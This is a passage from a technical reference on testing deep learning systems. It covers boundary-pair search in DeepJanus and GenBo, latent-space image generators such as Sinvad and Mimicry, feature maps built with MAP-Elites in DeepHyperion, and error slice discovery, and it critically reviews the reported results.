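All four differences are small and in the expected direction, but the last is not significant at the 5% level. The poor digit classifier makes nearly 18 times as many errors as the good one, yet its frontier is only about 3% closer to the reference. Much of the radius is probably the distance between ordinary handwriting and the font, which is the same for both classifiers.

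People saw a much clearer difference. Riccio and Tonella showed pairs of assessors one image from each classifier's frontier and asked which was easier to recognise. Both assessors chose the poor classifier's image 77 times and the good classifier's 4 times. For roads, both assessors agreed 79 times that the poor system's road was easier to drive, and 9 times that the good system's was. An engineer may therefore learn more from looking at the images and roads on the frontier than from its radius.

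The results also depend on how a tool alters its inputs. DLFuzz, which adds noise to pixels, found failures at a radius of 9.89 for the good digit classifier and 9.98 for the poor one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its images stay close to their seeds, so they are weak evidence of how much variation in handwriting each classifier can handle.

### When a boundary is acceptable

Every classifier has boundaries, so Riccio and Tonella ask whether the frontier crosses the set of valid inputs. A system passes their quality check if it fails only on inputs outside that set, and they treat any frontier input inside it as a defect. This follows ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for assisted driving under which manufacturers should identify unsafe situations and show that they are sufficiently implausible.

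The validity criterion for roads came from American highway design guidelines, which set a minimum bend radius of 47 feet (about 14 metres) at 15 mph, the speed of the simulated car. Of the 142 frontier roads on which the good driving system left its lane, only one met the guideline, by less than half a foot. For the poor system, 56 of 229 did. By this criterion, the good system very nearly passes and the poor one clearly fails.

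For digits, they showed 90 misclassified images from each frontier to people recruited online, one person per image. An image was valid if the person saw the same digit as in the seed. That was true of 82 images from the poor classifier's frontier, but also of 69 from the good one's. The people were less sure about the good classifier's images, with an average confidence of 0.46 for the valid ones compared with 1.52, on a scale from −2 to 2. Even so, a classifier with 99% accuracy misread dozens of digits that a person could read, and strictly applied, the criterion fails it. (The 69 out of 90 is a share of the images that the search found and is unrelated to how often the classifier would err in use.)

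The verdict depends heavily on which inputs the tester counts as valid. Some existing streets have tighter bends than road design guidelines allow, so a car that fails only on "invalid" roads could still fail on a real one. A pass also covers only what the search varied. The good driving system came close to passing on road shape under a clear sky, but that result doesn't cover rain or oncoming traffic.

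Like a flip point, a DeepJanus pair is evidence of local sensitivity, but its two inputs differ by a set of shifted control points that doesn't correspond to a named road feature. An engineer would want to know whether tight bends or many bends cause trouble, and feature maps address this by sorting tests by these characteristics.

### Boundary states on a familiar track

DeepJanus must generate new roads, but testers with a physical track usually can't change its shape. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents GenBo, which keeps the track and changes the car's starting position, direction and speed. A driving network that completes a track without trouble may still be unable to recover from some starting states on it.

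A state is valid if the car's centre is inside the lane, its speed is at most 30 km/h, and it points within 20° of the road's direction. The network recovers from a state if it keeps the car in the lane for the next 12.5 seconds. A boundary pair is one state from which the network recovers and one from which it doesn't, differing by at most 40 cm in position, 3 km/h in speed and 7.2° in direction.

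GenBo takes a state from a lap driven by an autopilot, which has access to the exact layout of the track, and pairs it with a slightly mutated copy. If the network recovers from both states, GenBo prepares a series of up to three harder pairs, each faster, further from the centre or at a sharper angle than the one before. It then bisects the series to find the boundary. Bisection saves simulations as long as each mutation makes driving harder, which Biagiola and Tonella confirmed as a general trend.

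In one pair for the best network, the car has the same position and direction in both states, but it stays on the road when it starts at about 24 km/h and leaves it at about 27 km/h. Because only speed differs, the pair is clear evidence of sensitivity to speed at that spot.

Simulations vary a little between runs, so some pairs are unreliable. GenBo repeats each new pair three times and keeps it if the outcomes differ as required at least twice. Biagiola and Tonella then ran each stored pair ten more times, but they kept any pair that straddled the boundary even once. Their counts therefore include some pairs that usually don't reproduce.

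They tested Dave-2, a widely studied network for keeping a car in lane, at four stages of training, along with the autopilot. All could complete the original track. Besides counting pairs, they measured how often each driver recovered when placed in the other drivers' boundary states:

| Driver | Pairs found | Radius | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, stage 1 | 10.7 | 0.63 | 16% |
| Network, stage 2 | 7.8 | 0.72 | 55% |
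| Network, stage 3 | 4.8 | 0.75 | 72% |
| Network, final | 5.9 | 0.73 | 70% |
| Autopilot | 1.3 | 0.75 | 99% |

The radius here is the average distance of the failing states from an ideal one (at rest, centred and aligned with the road), scaled from 0 to 1. It distinguishes the weakest network from the rest, but the autopilot has the same radius as a network that recovers far less often. A simpler evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutated one pair and kept the harder version, found an average of 1.8 pairs per driver, while GenBo found 6.1.

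Biagiola and Tonella then used the pairs as teaching material. They placed the autopilot in each state from which the network had failed, recorded its camera images and steering, and added them to the training data. After retraining the two best networks from scratch, they tested them on eight other tracks, with these average success rates:

| Network | Original | With GenBo's pairs | With the simpler search's pairs |
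|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 | 8.75% | 32.76% | 22.78% |
| Final | 18.75% | 32.50% | 19.52% |

Retraining with GenBo's pairs raised the two networks' success rates to 3.7 and 1.7 times their earlier values. Each network improved on four tracks and stayed at 1% or less on the other four. The stage 3 network, for example, went from 21% to 87% on one track but never completed three others, before or after retraining.

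The experiment doesn't show that these examples helped because they were near the boundary. The original training images came from an autopilot driving along the middle of the lane, so the networks had seen few examples of how to return to it. Almost any off-centre starting states might have helped. Retraining on the same number of randomly chosen valid states would test this, but Biagiola and Tonella compared GenBo only with the simpler search, which supplied fewer pairs.

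### Searching inside an image generator

Curves and car positions can't describe a photograph of a pizza, so for such images testers can have a network learn the smaller space. An image generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture resembling its training data. In latent-space search, the tester changes these numbers instead of the pixels, and the generator makes a picture from each new vector.

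Sinvad, an early tool of this kind, uses a variational autoencoder. One half compresses an image into a latent vector, and the other half rebuilds the image from that vector. Sinvad adds random noise to the vector and uses the classifier's output to decide which changes to keep. The resulting images generally look like the training data, but an altered image of a house number can stop showing the original number.

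Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this happens. They ran five generators on classifiers for MNIST digits, street photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object. Each test image started as a 5 in the digit tasks or a pizza in ImageNet, and the classifier labelled the final version as something else. Each generator produced 100 images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet. They recruited 220 people online, had two of them judge each image, and discarded images when the two disagreed about validity.

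An image was valid if people could assign it to any class in the task. A 5 that had turned into a clear 6 therefore counted as valid, unlike in the DeepJanus study, and a separate measure recorded whether the original label still applied. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of images that were valid, and the second is the percentage of the valid ones that kept their label:

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
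|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness, patches of pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixel noise | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Latent vector | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of an image generator | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Curves | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

Five tools each reported 100 failures on the house numbers, so comparing them by that count would show no difference. For Sinvad, the two assessors agreed that 67 of the images were valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so about six of the 100 were confirmed mistakes. The same calculation gives about 41 for DeepXplore, 35 for DLFuzz, 28 for Feature Perturbations and 4 for DeepJanus.

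The tools produced invalid images for different reasons. DeepXplore sometimes brightened or darkened an image until almost nothing was visible. DeepJanus had a poor input model, which redrew colour photographs as black and white outlines. Sinvad, unlike Feature Perturbations, does not keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. Riccio and Tonella suggest that this is why some of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures were incoherent patchworks.

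The generator may not have caused every lost label. DLFuzz makes small changes to pixels, and it is hard to see how these could turn half of the 5s into other numbers. Some of the original photographs were probably already hard to read, and ratings of the unaltered versions would show how many.

Hiring people to check every image is slow, so the study also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train an autoencoder on the classifier's training data and reject images that it reconstructs poorly, assuming that such images are unlike anything in the data. Overall, they accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the human verdicts 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people judged most of the images valid, so a rule that accepted everything would have been right for an average of 96% of the digits and 81% of the house numbers. SelfOracle, the better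 validator, was right for 83% and 76%.

The two validators rejected most of DeepXplore's digits because the backgrounds were not quite black, although people could read them. On ImageNet they accepted every image, including the patchworks, because the autoencoder had learned to rebuild the textures and edges found in almost any picture. Neither validator checks whether an image still matches its label, such as whether a 5 is still a 5.

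### Mixing two classes

Random changes to a latent vector give the tester little control over how the image changes. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mimicry, which tries to change an image more deliberately by blending it with an example of the class the classifier is most likely to confuse it with.

It relies on StyleGAN, a two-stage generator. The first stage converts random numbers and a chosen class into a latent vector with several layers, and the second turns those layers into an image. In one common version, StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control content such as overall shape and viewpoint. The next four affect texture and finer structure, and the last ones mainly set the colours. The network learns to separate these properties during training, without labels for them. A tester can therefore combine the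 shape of a truck with the colours of a car, which is hard to do with a single vector that isn't divided into layers.

Suppose the test concerns the digit 5. Mimicry proceeds as follows:

1. It generates a 5 and checks that the classifier labels it correctly.
2. It looks up the class with the second-highest probability, perhaps 6, and generates an example of it.
3. It blends the two latent vectors layer by layer. For each layer, w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁, where w₀ comes from the 5, w₁ from the 6, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1.
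4. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the weights until the classifier gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities.

The last step minimises the score |p₅ − p₆| / (p₅ + p₆). Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10 score 0.78, and probabilities of 0.48 and 0.46 score 0.02. If another class overtakes 6 during the search, the score uses that class in place of 6, which can help when a different boundary is closer. A second objective rewards new combinations of weights. Mimicry needs the classifier's probabilities but not access to its internal workings. It also needs a generator trained on similar data.

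Weißl and colleagues tested five classifiers of the same design, trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and ImageNet. They used only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all fish or birds. Accuracy was about 81% on CIFAR-10, 82% on ImageNet and above 90% on the rest. They compared Mimicry with Sinvad on all five datasets and with DeepJanus on the first three. Each method could use up to 15,000 classifier predictions per image.

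Weißl and colleagues measured how far the classifier's probabilities were from an exact tie between two classes. If it gives the two classes 0.48 and 0.46 and a third class the remaining 0.06, the distance from (0.5, 0.5, 0) is 0.07. If it is completely certain of one of the two, the distance is 0.71. They plot these distances without listing averages. Mimicry's distances were the smallest on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of eight comparisons, all but the one with Sinvad on MNIST.

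This measure favors Mimicry, because its search aims directly at a tie, while DeepJanus gets no further reward for balancing the probabilities once its pair straddles the boundary. A second measure, fairer to the other tools, is how often the original class dropped out of the classifier's top two, so that the image no longer tested the intended boundary. On ImageNet this happened to 7% of Mimicry's images and 59% of Sinvad's. On SVHN it happened to 1% of Mimicry's, 23% of Sinvad's and 28% of DeepJanus's.

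The added control makes Mimicry slower than Sinvad. With the same number of predictions, Mimicry took about 80 seconds per image on the four simpler datasets and almost seven minutes on ImageNet, while Sinvad took between 3 and 8 seconds.

About 20 people per dataset then looked at ten images from each method and selected every class they could recognise. The validity figures are the share of answers that named any class at all:

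| Dataset | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 94.4% | 75.7% | 81.6% |
| SVHN | 86.5% | 67.3% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 58.9% | – |
| ImageNet | 71.1% | 70.7% | – |

Mimicry leads everywhere, though only negligibly on ImageNet, and with ten images per method a few odd pictures could shift the figures noticeably. On ImageNet, only 25% of answers for Mimicry's images named either of the two classes being mixed, compared with 31% for Sinvad's. Weißl and colleagues explain that Sinvad mostly blurs the original photograph, so people can still recognise it, while Mimicry can produce an animal that nobody has seen before.

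The weights depend on how the search is set up as well as on the classifier, so they can't show on their own which features confuse it. On CIFAR-10, they tended towards 0 or 1 when the search rewarded new combinations, and spread out more evenly when Weißl and colleagues removed that reward. Even if the search always took its shapes from one class and its colours from the other, this wouldn't establish that shape confused the classifier. To test that, an engineer would have to change only the shape layers in many images and count how often the label changed.

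### More typical images, less variety

Generators like StyleGAN have a standard setting for making their output more realistic, called truncation. It moves each latent vector towards the average of all of them:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average vector and ψ is a number up to 1. Setting ψ = 1 changes nothing, while ψ = 0.6 moves a value from 2 above the average to 1.2 above it. The generator was trained on many examples near the average, so it produces good pictures there, but the pictures become more alike.

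Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested what this does to boundary images made by mixing classes in the style of Mimicry. For each setting they collected 25 images that had changed the classifier's label. Two assessors decided whether each was still a valid example of its original class, so here a valid image is also a confirmed mistake by the classifier. Diversity is the average perceptual difference between the valid images. The table gives validity first, then diversity:

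| Truncation | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ψ = 1) | 44% / 0.194 | 92% / 0.240 | 52% / 0.424 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 64% / 0.215 | 100% / 0.173 | 64% / 0.400 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 80% / 0.152 | 96% / 0.166 | 68% / 0.383 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 68% / 0.143 | 100% / 0.170 | 64% / 0.338 |
| Adaptive | 60% / 0.252 | 88% / 0.214 | 52% / 0.421 |

Between no truncation and ψ = 0.6, validity rises on all three datasets and diversity falls. The gain on MNIST is large, from 11 valid images to 20. Many of the other differences are only one or two images, so the table can't show whether 0.6 is better than 0.5.

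The adaptive method starts without truncation and lowers ψ only for starting images that fail an automatic quality check. On MNIST, it needed 161 starting images to fill its quota, compared with 455 at a fixed ψ of 0.6. Of its 15 valid results, 12 came from images that would otherwise have been discarded. It helped less on CIFAR-10, where it needed 255, compared with 118 at a fixed ψ of 0.5.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried truncation alone, without mixing classes. They lowered ψ step by step until the classifier's label changed. On FashionMNIST this took just 93 starting images, and the assessors accepted all 25 results. On the other two datasets they accepted 76% and 64%.

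Higher validity may come with a loss of useful inputs that the diversity score doesn't fully capture. Truncation removes unusual pictures first, such as a 7 with an odd slant or a car from a strange angle. Some of these are invalid, but others are real inputs of the kind that training data covers poorly. A tester who sets ψ low will spend less time on invalid inputs but may also miss the rare cases most likely to cause problems in use.

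### Images with no agreed label

Image generators usually take their oracle from the seed image. If the seed shows a 5, the tool assumes the altered image does too and counts any other answer as a failure. This assumption is weakest near a boundary between two classes.

Suppose a search has altered a 5 until ten people read it as a 5 and ten as a 6. The tool records a failure for a classifier that labels the image 6 and a pass for one that labels it 5. Neither label is more accurate, so the result can't help an engineer choose between the classifiers. It also makes no sense to ask which pen stroke caused the error, because nobody has established that there was an error.

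Mimicry's digits are often ambiguous. In the MNIST ratings, people chose the original class in 46% of answers and the target class in 42%, so they were about as divided as the classifier was. A near-tie is a sensible output for such an image. It would count against the classifier if almost everyone saw the same digit, which a tester can check by showing people the image before recording a failure.

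Searching for ties also favours the errors that are easiest to manage. When a classifier gives two classes almost equal probabilities, the surrounding software can detect this and refer the input to a person. A clear 5 that the classifier labels as a 6 with 99% confidence is more dangerous, and a search that stops at the boundary may never find it.

Wrong labels do further damage if the images are used for retraining. A developer who adds Sinvad's altered house numbers with their original labels will mostly teach the classifier that other numbers are 5s. GenBo avoids this problem because the car's position shows whether it left the lane, and the autopilot calculates the correct steering from the layout of the track, so neither answer is copied from the seed.

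## Feature maps: which combinations of input characteristics go with errors

A feature map is a grid that sorts tests by characteristics a person can name. DeepJanus does not provide such characteristics for its boundary pairs. Each axis of the map measures one characteristic, such as stroke boldness in a handwritten digit, and each cell holds tests with a particular combination of values.

The usual way to fill the grid is MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It looks for the best solution at each point of a user-defined feature space, rather than one best solution overall as an ordinary optimiser does. In testing, the "best" solution is the test on which the system does worst. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied the algorithm to a digit classifier and a simulated lane-keeping car.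 The tool, also called DeepHyperion, alters digits and roads using the same curve representations as DeepJanus.

### Keeping the worst test in each cell

DeepHyperion starts with a varied set of inputs, such as 800 handwritten 5s, and puts each one in the cell that matches its features. If several inputs belong in one cell, it keeps the one on which the system did worst. It then repeats three steps until time runs out:

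1. It picks an occupied cell at random and slightly mutates the input stored there.
2. It runs the system on the new input, scores the result, and measures the input's features to find its cell.
3. It stores the new input if the cell is empty or the current occupant has a higher score. Otherwise it discards the new input.

The score is the same margin that DeepJanus uses. Lower scores are worse, and a negative score means an error. For digits, the score is the confidence in the right class minus the highest confidence in any other class. If the network gives 0.55 to "5" and 0.40 to "6", an image of a 5 scores 0.15. For lane keeping, the score is the smallest distance between the car's centre and the edge of the lane, so a car that drifts at most 1.5 metres from the centre of a 4-metre lane scores 0.5.

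To find an input's cell, DeepHyperion multiplies each feature value by a constant and rounds down. Suppose a map of 5s has two features. Boldness is the number of light pixels (the digits are white on black), with a constant of 0.01, so digits with fewer than 100 light pixels count as thin and those with 100 to 199 as bold. Discontinuity is the total distance between separate parts of the stroke, with a constant of 0.2, so distances under 5 count as connected and those from 5 up to 10 as broken. At the start, the thin, connected cell holds a 5 with a score of 0.60, the bold, connected cell holds one with 0.40, and the other two cells are empty. Four updates might go like this:

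| Update | Parent | Light pixels | Gaps | Score | New digit's cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thin, connected | 80 | 1 | 0.35 | Thin, connected | Replaces the 0.60 |
| 2 | Bold, connected | 140 | 7 | 0.70 | Bold, broken | Fills an empty cell |
| 3 | Thin, connected | 75 | 6 | −0.10 | Thin, broken | Fills an empty cell |
| 4 | Bold, broken | 130 | 3 | 0.55 | Bold, connected | Discarded, since 0.40 is lower |

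The map now contains one error:

| | Connected | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Bold | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The digit from update 2 has the highest score, so a search that kept only the lowest scores would have dropped it. MAP-Elites keeps it because inputs compete only within their own cell. This works against the clustering that Sorokin and colleagues measured in the parking system, but it takes many tests. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018), which Mouret co-wrote, calls this the algorithm's main drawback. It also points out that solutions spread widely over a map can come from a small part of the search space, so a full map doesn't guarantee varied inputs.

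### Choosing the axes

The researchers chose the features by looking at examples. For digits, three of them examined 30 images, with two people rating each image on a five-point scale for any characteristic that seemed important. They discussed their disagreements, settled on four features and rated another 600 images, with one person rating each. For roads, four researchers did the same with 40 and then 400 examples.

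A search needs to measure these features automatically, so the researchers designed candidate metrics and calculated how well each one correlated with the human ratings. These were the best:

| Feature | Metric | Raters agreed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit boldness | Number of light pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
| Digit discontinuity | Distance between parts of the stroke | 100% | 0.90 |
| Digit rotation | Slope of a line fitted to the pixels | – | 0.43 |
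| Digit smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 |
| Road smoothness | Radius of the tightest bend | 95.8% | 0.58 |
| Road complexity | Number of turns | 87.5% | 0.63 |
| Road orientation | Range of compass directions covered | 89.5% | 0.66 |

Raters "agreed" if their scores were at most one point apart. Two people choosing at random from five points would agree 52% of the time by this rule, so 66% for digit smoothness is not much better than chance. (Rotation has no figure because the raters added it during their discussion.)

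Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in the ratings that the metric accounts for in a straight-line fit: 81% for discontinuity, 18% for rotation and about 0.25% for digit smoothness. An engineer who moves along the discontinuity axis can therefore expect the digits to look more and more broken, but the order along the rotation axis will often differ from what a person would see. Zohdinasab and colleagues left out the smoothness metric. A map that used it as an axis might still have shown a clear group of errors, but nobody could have described them as errors on jagged digits.

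Inconsistent ratings also lower the correlation, so a low one doesn't always mean that the metric is at fault. Even a metric with a high correlation may match human judgement less well on the digits the search produces, which are stranger than the ordinary handwriting the raters looked at.

For driving, the researchers added two measures of the car's behaviour: how much its steering angle varied and its average position in the lane. They took these from earlier work on driving quality and did not check them against ratings.

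### Comparison with other generators

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus and, on digits only, with the pixel-noise tool DLFuzz. Each run lasted an hour for digits and ten hours for driving, where one simulation takes minutes. The average number of failures per run was:

| Tool | Digits | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHyperion (range over different maps) | 1,163–7,292 | 140–213 |
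| DeepJanus | 43 | 5 |
| DLFuzz | 111 | – |

A tool could find thousands of failures that are nearly identical, so the researchers also placed each tool's results on a shared map with up to 25 cells per feature, then counted the filled cells and the cells containing failures. DeepHyperion had the highest counts on every map. On the map of digit rotation and boldness, it led the next best tool by more than 250 cells on both counts. On the map of steering variation and lane position, it found failures in an average of 53 cells, compared with 5 for DeepJanus.

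These counts favour DeepHyperion, whose purpose is to fill cells. DeepJanus returns only a small archive of boundary pairs and discards most of the inputs it generates. *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study, also counted the inputs that the other tools had discarded. An improved version of DeepHyperion then filled up to three times as many digit cells as the other tools, compared with up to eight times in the first study. On two of three driving maps, DeepJanus found failures in about as many cells as the improved DeepHyperion. Neither study included random sampling, which had covered the parking system's failures best.

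Some of the digit failures may not be real errors. The first study does not report asking people whether the misread images still looked like 5s. It also describes bold digits that the classifier misread because part of the stroke had closed into a circle, so they could pass for a 6 or a 9. The improved version reduces this problem by rejecting digits that have changed too much from the original image.

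### One failure, or mostly failures

A misread digit in a cell shows only that at least one input there fails. If 5% of the possible inputs in a cell fail, five independent tests have a 23% chance of finding a failure, and fifty tests have a 92% chance. A cell can therefore look error-prone just because the search tested more inputs from it.

The follow-up study shows directly that one failure is weak evidence about the rest of its cell. On the map of boldness and discontinuity, an average of 61 cells contained a generated failure even though the classifier had correctly classified every training image in them. Success on training images is expected, but it shows that those combinations of boldness and discontinuity didn't make an error inevitable.

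To find the cells where most inputs fail, Zohdinasab and colleagues divide the number of failures in each cell by the number of inputs the search generated there. They call this the misbehaviour probability. Since some cells contain only a few inputs, they also calculate a Wilson confidence interval, whose lower end is

L = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of failures, n is the number of inputs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. They highlight a cell if p is above 0.8 and L is above 0.65. Three cells could each display a misread digit and still be very different:

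| Inputs generated | Failures | Share | Lower end | Highlighted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.21 | No |
| 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 0.03 | No |
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 0.70 | Yes |

Even when every input fails, a cell needs at least eight of them before it passes the test.

The method handles small samples sensibly, but it wrongly treats the inputs as independent draws. Each new input is a slight mutation of one already on the map, and the map keeps the worst input in each cell. Twenty inputs could all be variants of one bad digit, and the interval would then greatly understate the uncertainty. The share of failures is also likely to be higher than among ordinary digits with the same features. An engineer could check this by collecting real handwriting that falls in a highlighted cell and counting the errors.

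The digit maps contained highlighted regions, including one for thin digits that lean to the left. On the driving maps, such regions appeared when one axis was the car's average position in the lane, but not when the axes were the number of turns and the tightest bend. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that features of the car's behaviour may be more useful than features of the road for describing failures. But a failure here means leaving the lane, so a car that fails has usually been driving near the edge. Linking failures to driving near the edge therefore partly restates the definition of failure, and is less useful to an engineer than linking them to sharp bends would be.

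### Steering the search towards useful cells

The improved version, DeepHyperion-CS, changes how the search picks the next input to mutate. It gives every input on the map a contribution score:

contribution score = mutants that entered the map / times selected

An input starts with a score of 1. If the search has selected it ten times and six of its mutants entered the map, its score is 0.6. The search favours inputs with high scores about half the time and otherwise picks at random. DeepHyperion-CS also stops the system's performance score from falling below −0.1, so it doesn't spend time replacing one error with a more extreme error in the same cell.

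Zohdinasab and colleagues found failures in significantly more cells with this version on five of six maps. On the map of digit rotation and discontinuity, the gain was over 120 cells, partly because the search reached strongly tilted digits that the original had missed. The advantage was smaller in driving, where the new version filled significantly more cells on only one of three maps.

A developer may already know which cell matters, for example because users of a deployed digit reader send in many thin, tilted digits that were rare in the training data. *DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) searches for failures in one chosen cell. It measures how many cells away each input is by adding up the steps along each axis, rounding partial steps up. Suppose the target cell covers 2 to 6 on one feature and 6 to 8 on another, and an input has the values 8 and 3. The input is 2 above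 the first range, which counts as one step because the cell is 4 wide there. It is 3 below the second range, which counts as two steps because the cell is 2 wide there. The distance is therefore 3. One version of the search minimises only this distance, and another uses NSGA-II to also seek errors and variety.

DeepAtash produced up to 29 times as many failures in and around the target as DeepHyperion. This is expected because DeepHyperion searches the whole map. Driving simulations are slower, so in *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) the same researchers added a surrogate model and reported an average of up to 60 times as many targeted failures as the baseline.

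The researchers also trained the system further on DeepAtash's results, and its accuracy on the targeted inputs rose from 0% to about 99%. The 0% doesn't measure the original system's overall performance, because DeepAtash returns only inputs that the system gets wrong. The researchers used half of these inputs for training and half for testing, so many of the test images probably closely resembled training images. Newly collected digits with the same features would be a harder test.

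### Explaining errors by pixels or by features

A feature map describes an error by properties of the whole input, such as "thin and tilted". Other techniques highlight the pixels or words that influenced the answer. *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) compared feature maps with two of these techniques, Integrated Gradients and LIME. Integrated Gradients gradually turns a blank image into the real one and adds up each pixel's influence on the answer along the way. LIME alters parts of the input many times, fits a simple linear model to the system's answers, and highlights the parts with the most weight.

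They used 250 misread 5s and 250 positive film reviews that a text classifier labelled negative. The features for reviews were the counts of positive words, negative words and verbs. To compare the techniques, they grouped the inputs by map cell and again by the similarity of their highlighted areas, then measured how well the two groupings matched. They scored each group by finding the share of its members that fell in each group of the other grouping, squaring these shares and adding them up. They then averaged the scores. A group split 77% to 23% scores 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65, and a perfect match scores 1.

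The average similarity to feature maps was 0.65 for Integrated Gradients and 0.64 for LIME. Zohdinasab and colleagues conclude that the two levels of explanation group the errors differently. These averages are hard to judge because the similarity measure doesn't correct for chance. The highest value, 0.94, came from a map with five cells and rotation as its only axis. If most of the digits fell in one of those cells, almost any grouping would have matched the map well.

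The researchers then showed ten misread digits and ten misread reviews to software engineering researchers, who completed 29 questionnaires on digits and 19 on reviews. For each error, the participants selected every explanation that seemed a possible reason for it:

| Explanation | Digits | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 24% | 39% |
| Integrated Gradients | 30% | 66% |
| LIME | 22% | 32% |
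| None of them | 37% | 13% |

Feature maps came second for both kinds of input. Across both surveys, participants rejected all three explanations 28% of the time. The best explanation depended on the error. For one 5 with a rounded top, 23 of the 29 participants chose Integrated Gradients, which highlighted the pixels that made the top look like a 9. Only five chose the feature map, whose features (boldness, rotation and discontinuity) can't describe the shape of a digit's top. For one review, 11 of 19 participants accepted the feature map's explanation that the review had more negative words than positive ones, and 14 accepted Integrated Gradients, which highlighted the word "stupid".

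The survey measured whether explanations seemed plausible, not whether they were correct. One could test the explanation for the review by deleting "stupid" and running the classifier again. Explanations can also guide a search. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses them to decide how to change an input, instead of mutating it at random.

### Causes that are not on the map

A feature map can't show the cause of an error unless that cause is one of the chosen features. Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that DeepHyperion may miss failures that don't line up with its features. It may also find such failures but make one of its features look responsible. Suppose a classifier misreads every 5 with a short top bar and no other 5s. If 30% of thin 5s and 5% of bold 5s have short bars, a map of boldness will show those percentages as error rates. An engineer might conclude that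 thin strokes cause the errors, but thickening the strokes would not fix them. If short bars were equally common in thin and bold 5s, both cells would have the same error rate and the map would show no pattern.

Redrawing the same 5s with thicker strokes would expose the mistake, because the errors would remain. DeepHyperion doesn't run this kind of test. Its mutations move points on the curves, which can change several features at once. A highlighted cell therefore shows an association between features and errors among the generated inputs.

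A map with more features is less likely to miss a cause of errors, but five features with 25 intervals each produce almost ten million cells. The DeepHyperion experiments used two features at a time, partly because larger maps are hard to display, so each map ignores the other features that the researchers measured. For example, a difference between thin and bold digits on the map of boldness and discontinuity could be due to rotation.

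Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2026), in *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*, derive the map's axes from a neural network. Their tool, DeepTheia, takes the values that a late layer of the network produces for an image and uses principal component analysis to reduce them to a few numbers, which are the image's coordinates on the map. This also works for ordinary photographs, for which nobody had managed to define measurable features by hand. In over 78% of cases, independent assessors could understand how the tool had grouped the errors.

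An automatic axis can capture a characteristic that no researcher thought of, but it has no name, and the researchers accept that single axes may be hard to interpret. A person has to look at the images in a cell and guess what they have in common. The analysis keeps the directions in which images vary most, so it may miss the cause of the errors if that cause lies in a direction with little variation. DeepTheia can take its features from the classifier under test or from a separate network. If the classifier makes errors because it misses some detail, its features will probably leave out the same detail.

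## Failures in an existing test set: finding the groups a model gets wrong

The searches described so far generate new tests. Many developers have only a labelled test set and the model's answers to it. They can't test new conditions, but they can search the existing examples for groups that the model often gets wrong. These examples are real inputs. Nobody chose them for their errors, so they avoid one problem of the braking study, where the search overrepresented collisions within each failure region.

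A group of examples with a describable property in common is called a slice. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define an error slice S as one that satisfies

E[ℓ(f(x), y) | (x, y) in S] > E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + ε

Here f(x) is the model's answer, y is the correct one, and ℓ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the two averages are error rates, and ε is the margin by which the group must be worse than the whole. The pedestrian detector at the start of this reference had an overall error rate of 5%. With ε = 0.2, its only error slice is rainy nights, which have an error rate of 90%. With ε = 0.1, all night images (17%) and all rainy images (19.5%) also qualify, although nearly all their errors come from rainy nights.

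A list of all the model's mistakes would also satisfy the inequality, but it would not help an engineer. Yu and colleagues therefore require the slice to be as coherent as possible, so that a person can see what its members have in common.

### Ranges and combinations of features

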